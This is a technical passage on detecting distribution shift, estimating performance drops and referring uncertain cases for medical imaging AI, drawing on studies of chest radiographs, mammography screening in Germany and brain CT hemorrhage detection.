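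Sample size also affected detection. With 4,000 images per batch, the p-value fell below 0.05 when images of male patients replaced 40% of the batch. With 500 images, it never fell below 0.1, even when they replaced half the batch. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 chest radiographs, and by then an alarm could be too late to help.

### Changes that the classifier ignores

A change in an image's features does not always change the classifier's answer. The last layer calculates each raw output as a weighted sum of the features, so changes to different features can cancel out. For example, if an output equals one feature minus another, adding 3 to both leaves the output unchanged. A network with many more features than outputs has many combinations of changes that cancel out.

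Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested drift detectors on two public chest radiograph classifiers, each with 1,024 features and 18 outputs. They changed the features only in ways that the last layer does not pass on to the outputs, and no output changed by more than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. A detector that compared the features raised an alarm in all six tests, while one that compared the raw outputs for five findings raised none.

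They then altered the radiographs themselves in 30 ways, such as by changing the brightness, adding noise or covering the center. The feature detector raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output detector in 52%. For a typical alteration, about 87% of the squared change in the features had no effect on the five outputs.

This limits the fetal ultrasound study's advice to monitor with whichever score detects shift best. The most sensitive detector may mostly find changes that don't affect the clinical model's outputs. An output detector avoids this problem, but outputs can change without the model becoming less accurate, as when more patients are ill and the model correctly reports more disease.

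### Testing only for harmful change

Some methods try to raise an alarm only if the model has become less accurate. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called D3M, based on disagreement between models. Many models can fit the same training data about equally well, and they mostly agree on familiar images. If they disagree much more on a new batch, the training data do not determine the right answers for those images, and the deployed model is more likely to be wrong.

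D3M has three stages:

1. **Train.** The last layer of the network produces a range of plausible raw outputs for each image instead of a single set. The deployed model's answer comes from averaging over this range.
2. **Calibrate.** Draw a batch of familiar images that the developer did not use for training. Sample 5,000 alternative sets of answers for the batch, and record the largest share of images on which any set disagrees with the deployed model. Repeat this for 1,000 batches.
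3. **Deploy.** Calculate the same number for a new batch of equal size. Raise an alarm if it falls in the top 10% of the values from familiar batches.

Suppose the largest disagreement is below 12 images in 90% of familiar 50-image batches. A new batch of the same size would raise an alarm if one set of answers disagreed on 20 images. The hospital doesn't need diagnoses or the original training images, which may be private.

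#### What the guarantee covers

Nguyen and colleagues prove their guarantees for an idealized two-class version of their algorithm, which searches every model that fits the training data well. The real algorithm approximates this search by sampling. The proofs also assume that the correct diagnosis for a given image is the same before and after deployment.

Under a harmless shift, the chance of a false alarm is at most the chosen level, such as 10%, plus a term that shrinks quickly as the training set grows. A shift counts as harmless here if no well-fitting alternative model disagrees with the deployed model more often on the new images than on familiar ones. A shift that increases this disagreement counts as harmful, even if the deployed model is still right.

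The paper gives a condition under which more disagreement would prove a loss of accuracy, but no shift can meet it. The condition limits the distance between the old and new distributions to κ and requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the error allowed on familiar data. If κ is 10 percentage points, disagreement must rise by at least 20 points. But a shift of that size can raise the probability of any event, including disagreement between two given models, by at most 10 points.

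Conversely, if accuracy really falls and the true rule is among the models considered, at least one well-fitting model must disagree more with the original model. D3M can still miss the fall because it tracks only the largest disagreement, which may not rise if another model already disagreed just as much on familiar images. Collecting more images will not help in that case. Nguyen and colleagues advise developers to make the original model as accurate as possible, which limits how much other well-fitting models can disagree with it on familiar images.

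#### What the experiments tested

Two of the four datasets contain images. CAMELYON-17 is the lymph-node tissue dataset from FD-Shifts, and its shift is a new hospital. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of small everyday photographs on which models trained on CIFAR-10 do slightly worse. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data after deployment. The relative Mahalanobis score is a variant of the Mahalanobis score meant to discount features unrelated to the classes.

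| Share of harmful shifts detected | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hospital, D3M | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| New hospital, Detectron | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| New hospital, relative Mahalanobis | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| New photographs, D3M | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| New photographs, Detectron | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| New photographs, relative Mahalanobis | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

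D3M performed about as well as Detectron and detected the new hospital much faster than the distance score did. The new photographs lowered accuracy, but the distance score rarely detected them, which is the opposite problem from a harmless alarm.

These results may be optimistic. Nguyen and colleagues chose D3M's settings partly by how well they detected the harmful shifts, which a hospital cannot do for a future shift. They also counted only training runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on familiar data. A hospital could apply the false-alarm check itself, which requires only familiar data.

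More importantly for medical imaging, the D3M paper used only hospital records, not images, to test whether the method ignores harmless change. A model predicted which patients would die within 14 days, using data from more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. The model's performance barely changed after 2017, and D3M raised few alarms compared with other methods. It is not yet known whether D3M would also ignore a new scanner that doesn't hurt a model's performance.

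### Estimating the drop without diagnoses

Other methods estimate how much performance has changed. The simplest uses the model's average confidence as an estimate of its accuracy. This works only if the model is well calibrated, and distribution shift can damage calibration too.

Badea and colleagues tested a related method on chest radiographs. They measured how far the average predicted probabilities for five findings had moved since a reference batch, and used this to estimate the rise in the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared gap between each predicted probability and the correct label (1 if the finding is present, 0 if not), so lower scores are better.

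They fitted the relationship on nine types of image alteration with one classifier, then tested it on a tenth type with the other classifier. Across all such combinations, the estimates were off by 0.0068 on average, about half the 0.0148 error from always guessing the average rise in the fitting data. This was still about 12% of the classifiers' normal Brier score of 0.056. Estimates based on changes in the features were no better than guessing the average rise.

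The result did not hold for other measures of performance. When estimating a drop in AUROC, the same method had 1.63 times the error of the simple guess, while one of the feature-based estimates had 0.57 times the guess's error. A hospital would have to decide which measure it cares about before choosing an estimator.

The method also needs diagnoses for earlier shifts to learn the relationship, although it needs none for the new batch. The alterations were artificial, and both classifiers had an average AUROC below the 0.75 minimum set by Badea and colleagues. They found a similar advantage for the Brier score with two other networks, whose AUROCs reached 0.765 and 0.772, but they used the same patients and alterations.

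Badea and colleagues also describe how Flühmann and colleagues estimated the numbers of true and false positives and negatives in chest radiography without labels, but caution that any such estimate can fail if a shift changes the model's confidence without changing its errors, or the reverse.

### A change that no image can show

Monitoring without diagnoses cannot detect when the correct diagnosis for a given image changes. Suppose a new guideline recommends referring patients with grade 1 diabetic retinopathy, but the model still refers only from grade 2. The patients, cameras and photographs stay the same, so every image-based test gives the same result as before, and the model's outputs and its disagreement with other models don't change either.

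In the data used by Koch and colleagues, about 7% of test images are grade 1. The classifier was 94% accurate at deciding whom to refer, but its accuracy could fall to about 87% under the new guideline. More data or a better detector would not reveal this drop, because the images are identical under both guidelines.

A developer can assume that such changes don't happen, as the D3M proofs do, or obtain some new diagnoses. *TRIAGE* (2026) recommends combining indirect signals, such as changes in predicted risk and confidence, with periodic tests on newly labeled patients. It also recommends monitoring subgroups separately, because a stable average can hide a decline in one of them.

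### Why a harmless shift may still need investigation

A drift alarm can be useful even if the model's answers are still right. Kore and colleagues suggest using it to decide when to pay for new labels. A hospital that can't afford to have radiologists check the model every month could have them check it after an alarm instead. It would still need occasional checks without an alarm, since some harmful changes don't trigger one.

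Drift can also make a hospital's performance checks misleading. In an example adapted from Kore and colleagues, a hospital audits 90 men and 10 women each month because 90% of its patients are men. The model is wrong for 7 of the men and 2 of the women, an error rate of 9%. If the patient population later shifts to 90% women, the true error rate rises to about 19%, but the audit still shows 9% because it samples mostly men. A drift alarm would prompt the hospital to change the sample.

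Badea and colleagues add that a change in the features may point to a fault in the scanner settings, image processing or data routing. They recommend investigating these causes when the outputs are stable, and withdrawing the model only if there is other evidence of harm, such as new diagnoses or a validated estimate of error.

### What regulators ask manufacturers to monitor

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor a device's performance and safety throughout its lifetime. They must have a surveillance plan, keep the analysis of benefits and risks up to date, and inform the authorities if they need to take corrective action. Koch and colleagues propose drift tests as one part of this monitoring. An alarm would start an investigation into its cause and whether performance could have dropped. They state that not every shift requires corrective action.

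Kore and colleagues also cite US guidance, including principles for good machine-learning practice that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published in 2021. They interpret such guidance as calling for developers to evaluate a model on the patients it serves and to keep monitoring it. In 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real-world use, but that request does not itself require anyone to monitor drift or accuracy.

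## Referring uncertain cases in mammography and brain CT

A drift alarm applies to a whole batch of images, but a radiologist has to decide whether to trust a model's answer for one patient. Researchers have tried safeguards for that decision in breast cancer screening and head CT. The error-detection benchmarks mostly compared confidence scores across many thresholds. A clinic has to choose one threshold in advance, which determines how many exams its radiologists read and how many errors go undetected.

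### Two thresholds on one score

In Germany's breast screening program, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulated handing part of one radiologist's work to software from Vara, a German company that funded the study.

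The software gives each exam a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for exams that look more suspicious. Two thresholds divide the exams into three groups:

- Below the lower threshold, the software classifies the exam as normal.
- Above the upper threshold, it classifies the exam as suspicious. Leibig and colleagues call this the safety net.
- Between the two, it is not confident, and the radiologist decides.

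This resembles softmax confidence, except that each answer has its own cut-off. A screening program can therefore limit missed cancers and false positives separately.

Leibig and colleagues set the thresholds on validation exams from six screening sites. They tried four lower thresholds, with 95% to 99% of cancers scoring above them, and four upper thresholds, with 95% to 99% of normal exams scoring below them. They looked for the combination, out of 16, that most increased sensitivity (the share of cancers found) without reducing specificity (the share of normal exams correctly classified as normal). They chose 97% for the lower threshold and 98% for the upper one.

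They then applied these thresholds to 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from two other sites, weighting the results to match the real mix of cases in screening. A single radiologist had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 93.4%, compared with 84.6% and 91.3% for the software alone and 89.8% and 94.3% for the two combined. The combination did best because the software was more accurate on the exams it classified with high confidence. Its AUROC for detecting cancer was 0.982 on those exams and 0.951 on all exams.

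The software correctly dismissed 63.0% of exams as normal, not counting those flagged by the safety net. If about 2% of normal exams also exceeded the upper threshold, as in the validation data, the software decided roughly 65% of all exams.

### The price of finding one more cancer

As with skin lesions, average error is a poor guide in mammography, because calling every mammogram normal without reading it would be wrong for only about 0.6% of women. A screening program instead has to decide how many unnecessary reviews it would accept to avoid missing one cancer.

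The table applies the results from the two new sites to 10,000 women, assuming that 60 have a cancer that double reading would find. A needless review is a normal exam that the radiologist or the software sends to the consensus conference.

| Who decides | Normal exams dismissed by software | Cancers missed | Needless reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | None | 7.7 | 660 |
| Software alone | 91.3% | 9.2 | 860 |
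| Both, thresholds at 95% and 99% | 73.8% | 7.9 | 410 |
| Both, thresholds at 97% and 98% | 63.0% | 6.1 | 570 |
| Both, thresholds at 99% and 95% | 44.5% | 4.0 | 890 |

The last three rows use the same software and the same scores, so the AUROC is identical in all of them. Moving from the first of these settings to the second finds 1.8 more cancers and adds 160 needless reviews, or about 90 per additional cancer. Moving from the second to the third adds about 150 needless reviews per additional cancer. A screening program that considers one missed cancer as bad as 100 needless reviews should choose the second setting. It should choose the first if its figure is 50 reviews, and the third if its figure is 200. This comparison leaves out reading time, which also increases as the software dismisses fewer exams.

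The simulation included only cancers that screening had found, not those that both radiologists had missed and that appeared before the next screening round. Every option's true sensitivity is therefore lower than the table shows.

### The software in routine screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied a later version of the software at 12 German sites. The analysis covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists between July 2021 and February 2023.

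Radiologists chose for each exam whether to use Vara's viewer. The viewer tagged some exams as normal. If a radiologist judged an exam unsuspicious but its score was above the upper threshold, the viewer displayed a warning and marked the suspicious area. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the exam's two readers used the viewer. The other 201,079 women formed the control group.

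After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, a result compatible with no true difference.

The adjustment matters because exams were not randomly assigned to the groups. Some radiologists used Vara's viewer to read the exams tagged as normal and then switched to other software for the rest, partly because the viewer at first lacked a useful zoom function. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to exams that were about equally likely to be in either group, based on the pair of readers and the software's tag. Before the correction, the recall rate was higher in the AI group (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000), so the favorable recall comparison depends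 on the statistical model. Several alternative analyses gave results similar to the adjusted ones.

About 0.6 of the additional 1.0 cancer per 1,000 women was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue. Some of these tumors might never have harmed the patient, so a program that weights every missed cancer equally would overstate the benefit of finding these tumors.

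### What the German study can say about referral

The study tested the software as an aid to radiologists. They still read every exam, including those tagged as normal, so the study did not test the referral rule itself.

It does provide a check on the exams that the rule would have dismissed. The software tagged 262,055 exams (56.7%) as normal, and radiologists found cancer in 45 of them, or about one in 5,800 of these exams and 1.6% of all the cancers found. The true number is probably higher, since radiologists using the viewer could see the tag and may have looked less carefully. They found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 normal-tagged exams in the AI group and 2.3 in the control group. These rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and the radiologists' choice of viewer may also have affected the rates.

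Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened in the AI group if nobody had read the normal-tagged exams. The 20 cancers would have been missed, and 1,905 recalls would not have happened. Among these exams, it took about 95 recalls to find one cancer, compared with seven in the AI group as a whole. If the exams had gone unread, the adjusted detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and the recall rate would have been 15.0% lower.

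The reported 56.7% reduction in reading workload in this scenario is the share of exams removed. Reading time would fall by only about 43%, because exams tagged normal took an average of 39 seconds to read, compared with 67 seconds for the others. A hospital that based its staffing on the number of exams removed would have too few radiologists.

The scenario assumes that radiologists would perform just as well if they saw only the remaining exams. It also cannot include cancers that the software and both readers missed, which Eisemann and colleagues planned to look for in two to three years of follow-up.

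### Five outside opinions on a closed product

Vara could set thresholds on its own software's scores, but a hospital that buys a product to detect intracranial hemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull) may receive only a yes-or-no answer. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking each answer against other networks. The figures here come from the May 2025 preprint of the study, which *npj Digital Medicine* published that October.

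Their ensembled monitoring model works as follows:

1. Train five networks of different designs to detect hemorrhage, using 18,370 scans from a public competition.
2. Give each new scan to the commercial product and to the five networks.
3. Count how many of the five agree with the product.
4. Use the count to tell the radiologist whether to have more, the same or less confidence in the product's answer.

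If the product reports a bleed, confidence increases when all five networks agree with it, stays the same when three or four do, and decreases when two or fewer do. If the product reports no bleed, confidence also increases when all five agree, but decreases only when none do.

Fang and colleagues tested this on 2,919 scans from their own hospital, 1,315 of which showed a bleed. The FDA-cleared product missed 532 of the bleeds, giving it a sensitivity of about 60%, and wrongly reported a bleed on 60 other scans. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2026) reports a pooled sensitivity of 94.5% in a meta-analysis of 51 studies, so this product left unusually many errors for a monitor to find.

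| Product's answer | Networks that agreed | Scans | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | All five | 653 | 21 (3%) |
| Bleed | Fewer than five | 190 | 39 (21%) |
| No bleed | All five | 964 | 117 (12%) |
| No bleed | Fewer than five | 1,112 | 415 (37%) |

Agreement clearly separates more reliable answers from less reliable ones. But in 138 scans, all five networks agreed with a wrong answer, which could give a radiologist false confidence. Most of these scans showed either a very subtle bleed or something else that looked like blood. Pairwise Dice has the same weakness, although the networks here are separate from the product and differ in design.

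The 12% error rate for unanimous "no bleed" answers is high partly because 45% of the scans in the test set showed a bleed. If 15% had shown one, close to the hospital's average of 17%, the same results would imply an error rate of about 3%.

### Counting bleeds instead of accuracy

Fang and colleagues judged the monitor by comparing two percentages: the relative gain in accuracy if radiologists corrected every wrong answer in the low-confidence group, and the rate of false alarms, meaning correct answers that the monitor put in that group. For "no bleed" answers, the balance was favorable only when 30% of scans showed a bleed, not at 15% or 5%.

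The two percentages seem to have different denominators, however. The reported figures fit together if the gain applies only to scans with that answer and the false alarms are a share of all scans. On that reading, they give these counts per 1,000 scans:

| Scans with a bleed | Bleeds the product missed | Missed bleeds flagged | Correct "no bleed" answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 121 | 23 | 11 |
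| 150 | 61 | 11 | 13 |
| 50 | 20 | 4 | 14 |

Even in the last row, radiologists would find one missed bleed for every three or four needless reviews. Because a missed brain hemorrhage can be fatal, many hospitals would accept that ratio. Comparing accuracy with false alarms hides this because it gives missed bleeds and needless reviews similar weight.

The larger problem is that the monitor flags only about a fifth of the missed bleeds. A hospital could instead flag every "no bleed" answer on which the five networks did not all agree. With 150 bleeds per 1,000 scans, this would catch 47 of the 61 missed bleeds instead of 11, but it would also flag about 370 correct answers instead of 13. Each additional bleed caught would require about ten more needless reviews. Fang and colleagues warn that too many false alarms waste radiologists' time and reduce their trust in the monitor.

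They chose the agreement levels using radiologists' advice and the product's accuracy at each level. They don't describe using a separate set of scans for this choice, so the results may be somewhat better than a new hospital would get.

### The reader's own errors

Failure AUROC does not depend on what happens after a referral, but the patient benefits only if the radiologist then gets the answer right.

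Fang and colleagues assume that radiologists always detect the bleeds on referred scans. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026) reports that one reader in an emergency radiology department missed 24 of 176 bleeds and another missed 8. Readers might miss a larger share on scans where the five networks disagree, since many of those bleeds were subtle. The looser rule would then prevent fewer missed bleeds than the count of 47 suggests.

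The mammography simulation is more realistic on this point because it used the radiologists' original decisions. With the chosen thresholds, the software and radiologists together missed 6.1 of 60 cancers. If the lower threshold dismissed 3% of cancers at the new sites, as it did in the validation data, the software missed about 1.8 of them and radiologists missed the other 4.3 after the software had correctly referred them. Improving the software's decisions about what to dismiss would therefore not prevent most of the misses.

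The simulation was less realistic about the safety net because it assumed that radiologists would accept every warning. In the German screening study, radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 warnings displayed (48%). The accepted warnings led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Some of the rejected warnings may also have been correct, but only follow-up can establish this.

### New sites and new scanners

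Leibig and colleagues tested their thresholds at two sites that had supplied no training data. The share of exams correctly dismissed as normal was 63.0% at these sites, close to the 60.7% on test exams from the original six. But the new sites belonged to the same national program, and their scanners came from the same three manufacturers as those in the main test.

The later German study included scanners from five manufacturers. Vara had calibrated the thresholds to tag 60% of exams as normal and to trigger the safety net for 1.5%, and the observed shares were 56.7% and 1.5%. The close match is reassuring about workload, but it doesn't show that sensitivity was equally stable. The study's main text does not state whether any of the 12 sites had supplied training data. Vara also updated the models three times during the study, so the results do not come from one fixed model.

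*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that a trial deployment of Google's mammography system at 12 sites in England's National Health Service revealed a distribution shift, and that the threshold needed recalibration. The system did not influence patients' care during the trial, so the problem was found before it could cause harm.

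For brain CT, Fang and colleagues trained the five networks on public data and tested them on scans from their own hospital. They do not state whether that hospital had contributed to the public data. The product's manufacturer has not disclosed its training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether the product was trained on scans from the test scanners.

The performance of a closed product can vary widely between hospitals. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* (2025) lists two studies of the product Rapid ICH. When the product reported a bleed, it was right 95.6% of the time in the first study and 44.7% in the second. About half of the scans in the first study showed a bleed, compared with 12% in the second. The lower share of bleeds alone would have reduced the figure to about 74%. The rest of the drop came mainly from lower specificity, which was 95.3% in the first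 study and 84.4% in the second. A hospital would need to check the agreement levels on its own labeled scans even if it used the same product as Fang and colleagues.

Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a policy brief by Fang and four colleagues, recommends that policymakers consider requiring vendors to monitor their products after deployment. It acknowledges that uncertainty is only one part of oversight, because flawed input data or poor image quality can also undermine a model. The five networks must output "bleed" or "no bleed" even when a scan is too blurred for anyone to tell which is correct.

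## When an unfamiliar image is the right thing to flag

Failure detection requires a prediction that could have been correct, and some images don't allow one. A model that grades diabetic eye disease will still return a grade for a chest radiograph, but no grade can be correct. Every such image is both an outlier and a failure, so a good shift detector catches all of these errors.

A detector for such images can also be simple. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the medical AI company VUNO, tested an input check for retinal models. The check accepts ordinary color photographs of the retina and rejects everything else, including chest X-rays, brain MRI, skin photographs and other kinds of retinal image. It calculates 39 features, such as how circular the bright area is and whether the corners are dark, and passes them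 to a collection of decision trees. On 15,234 external images it had an AUROC of 1.000 and, at one-eighth resolution, an accuracy of 99.9%. The check took 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, compared with 183 for a neural network.

The external test was fairly easy. Only 597 of the images were ordinary retinal photographs, so rejecting everything would have been 96% accurate. The study also lists the same skin and endoscopy collections in both its development and external data, so the check had already learned at least some of the kinds of outlier in the test. But a retinal clinic mostly needs protection from grossly wrong images like these.

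The benefit depends on how often such mistakes happen. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 images sent to a retinal model are not retinal photographs, and the model misreads 8% of the rest. A perfect input check would prevent 10 errors and leave about 800. The check is worth having because it requires almost no resources, but the clinic still needs a way to find the other errors.

### When the failure label misses the problem

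The failure label can also be too narrow. Suppose a classifier trained to answer "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" receives a film showing a lung tumor, and its training set contained no tumors. If it answers "no pneumonia", it is correct, so the case is labeled a success. But if the clinic leaves the film unread because of that answer, the patient may be harmed. A shift detector might flag the film for review because the tumor is unfamiliar.

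The narrow label does little harm if a radiologist reads every film anyway. If the software decides which films go unread, its task is to find films that need no attention, and a developer could grade it on that task instead. "No pneumonia" would then count as a failure on this film, and the two labels would agree again. But someone would have to check the test films for every disease that matters. When nobody can list those diseases in advance, shift detection is a substitute that takes less work.

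One of the three classifiers in *OpenMIBOOD* sorts brain MRI scans into people with normal cognition and people with Alzheimer's disease, and its outliers include scans showing strokes and large tumors. A person with a tumor may have normal cognition, so the classifier can be right about a scan that a doctor would urgently want to see. On the group of outliers that contains these scans, softmax confidence had an OOD AUROC of 0.54 and the Mahalanobis score had 0.96. However, the Mahalanobis score also reached 0.96 on scans that differed only in the scanner or the type of MRI, so it may have detected how the outside hospitals took their scans rather than the disease.

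Anthony and Kamnitsas objected that the failure label counts a lucky right answer as a success, but this alone is not a reason to prefer shift detection. If a two-class model in effect guesses on images it can't interpret, half of its answers will be right, but a safeguard should still refer all the images. A shift detector would do so, and so would a failure detector that estimated the risk accurately, because a 50% error rate is far higher than usual.

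Other users have no single model to evaluate. A research group may want to remove scans of the wrong body part from an archive before training a model. A hospital may want one check in front of ten products, each of which would produce its own failure labels. *OpenMIBOOD* describes a public challenge in which detectors learn from scans such as brain MRI of healthy adults and then look for unseen conditions and artificial damage. The detectors' performance varied widely between types of anomaly, and none was reliable enough for immediate clinical use.

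Unfamiliarity can also warn of ordinary errors. In *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, Azizmalayeri (2026) studied models that use tabular patient data, not images. Their intensive care and fall-risk predictions were worse for out-of-distribution patients. Existing detectors found obvious outliers but struggled with subtle ones.

### How OpenMIBOOD labels a new scanner

*OpenMIBOOD* covers cells in tissue slides, surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations, and brain scans. Its "covariate-shifted in-distribution" group includes slides from another scanner and video frames with surgical smoke.

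An earlier benchmark for everyday photographs grouped such images with the ordinary ones, so it penalized detectors for flagging them. *OpenMIBOOD* keeps them separate and rewards detectors for flagging them, even though their name includes "in-distribution". It argues that medical developers often have too little data to make a model work on every scanner, so detecting a shift may be more useful than trying to make the model cope with it. Under this benchmark, a shift can therefore deserve an alarm without counting as out-of-distribution.

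Some people in *OpenMIBOOD*'s brain dataset had CT scans as well as MRI. The possible answers are the same for both, so the change from MRI to CT is strictly a covariate shift. *OpenMIBOOD* still counts the CT scans as near-OOD, because it puts images in that group if their differences are large enough to make unreliable classification likely. The outlier label therefore depends partly on a prediction that the classifier is likely to fail. The main results report the classifier's performance only on familiar images, so they don't show whether that prediction was right.

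| OOD AUROC | Tissue slides | Surgical video | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, softmax | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Covariate shift, Mahalanobis | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Near-OOD, softmax | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Near-OOD, Mahalanobis | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

FD-Shifts found that OOD methods had an advantage on new classes, but it did not test this on medical data. The near-OOD rows suggest that the advantage extends to medicine.

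The AUROC of 0.32 for surgical smoke is harder to interpret. It means that the classifier was usually more confident on smoky frames than on clear ones. That is poor if the aim is to detect smoke, but the confidence was justified if the classifier still identified the instruments correctly. The benchmark's best detector, which combines Mahalanobis distances from many layers, also detected moderate smoke poorly. *OpenMIBOOD* suggests that a network trained to recognize instruments barely encodes smoke elsewhere in the frame. If so, that smoke is also unlikely to change the network's answer.

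Unfamiliar instruments are more worrying. When the classifier labeled a frame "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar frames and 94% on frames showing robotic instruments in kidney operations on pigs. A safeguard based on softmax would tend to accept the labels on the pig frames before those on the familiar ones.

### What a classifier's scores measure

The case for flagging unfamiliar images assumes that a detector can find them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual scores are unsuited to this because they come from a classifier that was trained for a different task.

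A network trained to separate cats from dogs needs only features that differ between the two, so training doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes both from an airplane. Its softmax confidence measures how strongly it favors one of its own labels, and a feature distance measures how unusual an image's features are. Neither is the probability that the image came from another distribution, so an ordinary but ambiguous image can have low confidence, and an outlier can have typical features and high confidence.

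Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network that recognized airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. When they gave it pictures of dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, because the network had not been trained to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis score had an OOD AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

To estimate the best result that any feature-based detector could reach with larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar images and outliers, an advantage a real detector wouldn't have. Even this classifier could not fully separate the difficult outliers from the familiar images. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is a slight overstatement because a more flexible classifier might do better. Earlier layers can also retain information that the last layer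 has lost, which probably helps explain why the best detector in *OpenMIBOOD* used many layers.

Larger models reduce the problem without removing its cause. Li and colleagues set each threshold to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. On a difficult set of new classes, softmax confidence then let through 83% of the outliers with a ResNet-18 and 56% with a very large DINOv2 transformer. The average over 14 networks and three sets of outliers was 66.5%. A larger network learns more features, and some of them will distinguish a given outlier, but its training gives us no way to tell which ones. Keeping only the feature directions that best revealed one set of outliers raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but those directions made other outliers harder to detect.

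More training data can even hurt methods that rely on disagreement between plausible models. As familiar images accumulate, fewer models remain plausible, so disagreement shrinks on outliers too.

Training on outliers has a different cost. A method called outlier exposure adds a second term to the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = error on familiar images + α × distance from an even split on outliers

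The second term pushes the network to give every class the same probability when the input is an outlier. With α = 0.5, this helped a ResNet-18 detect most of the new classes that Li and colleagues tried. But its accuracy on familiar classes fell by more than 10% under covariate shift, such as image corruption. If medical models behave the same way, a hospital would get better warnings about new diseases but more errors on images from a new scanner.

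An extra "other" class works only for outliers that resemble those in the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards, porcupines and an "other" class of cups and skyscrapers. It recognized bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters and mice. VUNO's check can succeed because the wrong images in a retinal clinic are mostly of predictable kinds, while unseen diseases are much less predictable.

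Li and colleagues conclude that developers must choose whether a model should cope with a shift or flag it. They expect many users to prefer a model that copes with noisy images or images from different hospitals.

### When confusing errors with outliers is harmless

Half of this criticism is weaker if the aim is to prevent wrong answers. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, consider a safeguard that should accept only correct answers on familiar classes. It should refer both errors and images of new classes, so confusing the two does no harm. Low confidence on an ambiguous familiar image is therefore useful whenever the model misclassifies that image.

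They also measured a problem that Jaeger and colleagues had described in OOD tests. The energy score, which combines a classifier's raw outputs without converting them to probabilities, separated photographs of new species from familiar images better than softmax did, but only because it gave higher confidence to familiar images that the classifier got wrong. It was no better than softmax at separating the new species from images the classifier got right.

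The other half of the criticism is right, because a confident answer on an outlier is dangerous whether the goal is to detect failures or distribution shift. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, prove that softmax confidence can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions about new classes, even if the classifier has learned the familiar classes perfectly. For example, a model trained only to distinguish bacterial from viral pneumonia could confidently assign one of those diagnoses to a patient who has tuberculosis.

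| Film | True chance of bacterial | Viral | Tuberculosis | Softmax confidence | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The model can divide its probability only between bacterial and viral pneumonia. On film B, the bacterial form is nine times as likely as the viral, so the model's confidence is 0.90 even though both are improbable. The safeguard would refer film A first.

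Combining errors and outliers into one score is also a problem if the hospital responds to them differently, because the score doesn't indicate which response is needed. A technician can replace a wrong file, but a radiologist has to read a difficult case.

### One rule that includes both goals

Narasimhan and colleagues derive the best possible rule for referring both errors and outliers. It refers an image if

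(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − p) + c_out × r > c_in

Here p is the true probability of the most likely familiar class, so 1 − p is the chance of an ordinary error. The ratio r is the frequency of such an image among outliers divided by its frequency among familiar images. The penalty for referring a familiar image is c_in, and the penalty for accepting an outlier is c_out. These penalties depend on how bad each outcome is relative to the others, how many cases the hospital can review and the share of outliers.

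If c_out is zero, only the chance of an ordinary error matters, and the rule is pure failure detection. If the two constants add up to 1, the error term disappears and the rule is pure shift detection. Most hospitals would need something in between. The rule treats every accepted outlier as a mistake, so it suits images of the wrong body part or a new disease, but not images from a new scanner, which the model may still get right.

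Suppose an image has r = 10, and the model would misread it 5% of the time if it were familiar. The chance that the model's answer is wrong is 5.9% if 0.1% of all incoming images are outliers, 14% if 1% are, and 55% if 10% are. An ideal failure detector would therefore use evidence of unfamiliarity and give it more weight as outliers became more common.

Nobody knows r for outliers that haven't arrived yet, so practical methods use a feature score in its place.

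### SIRC

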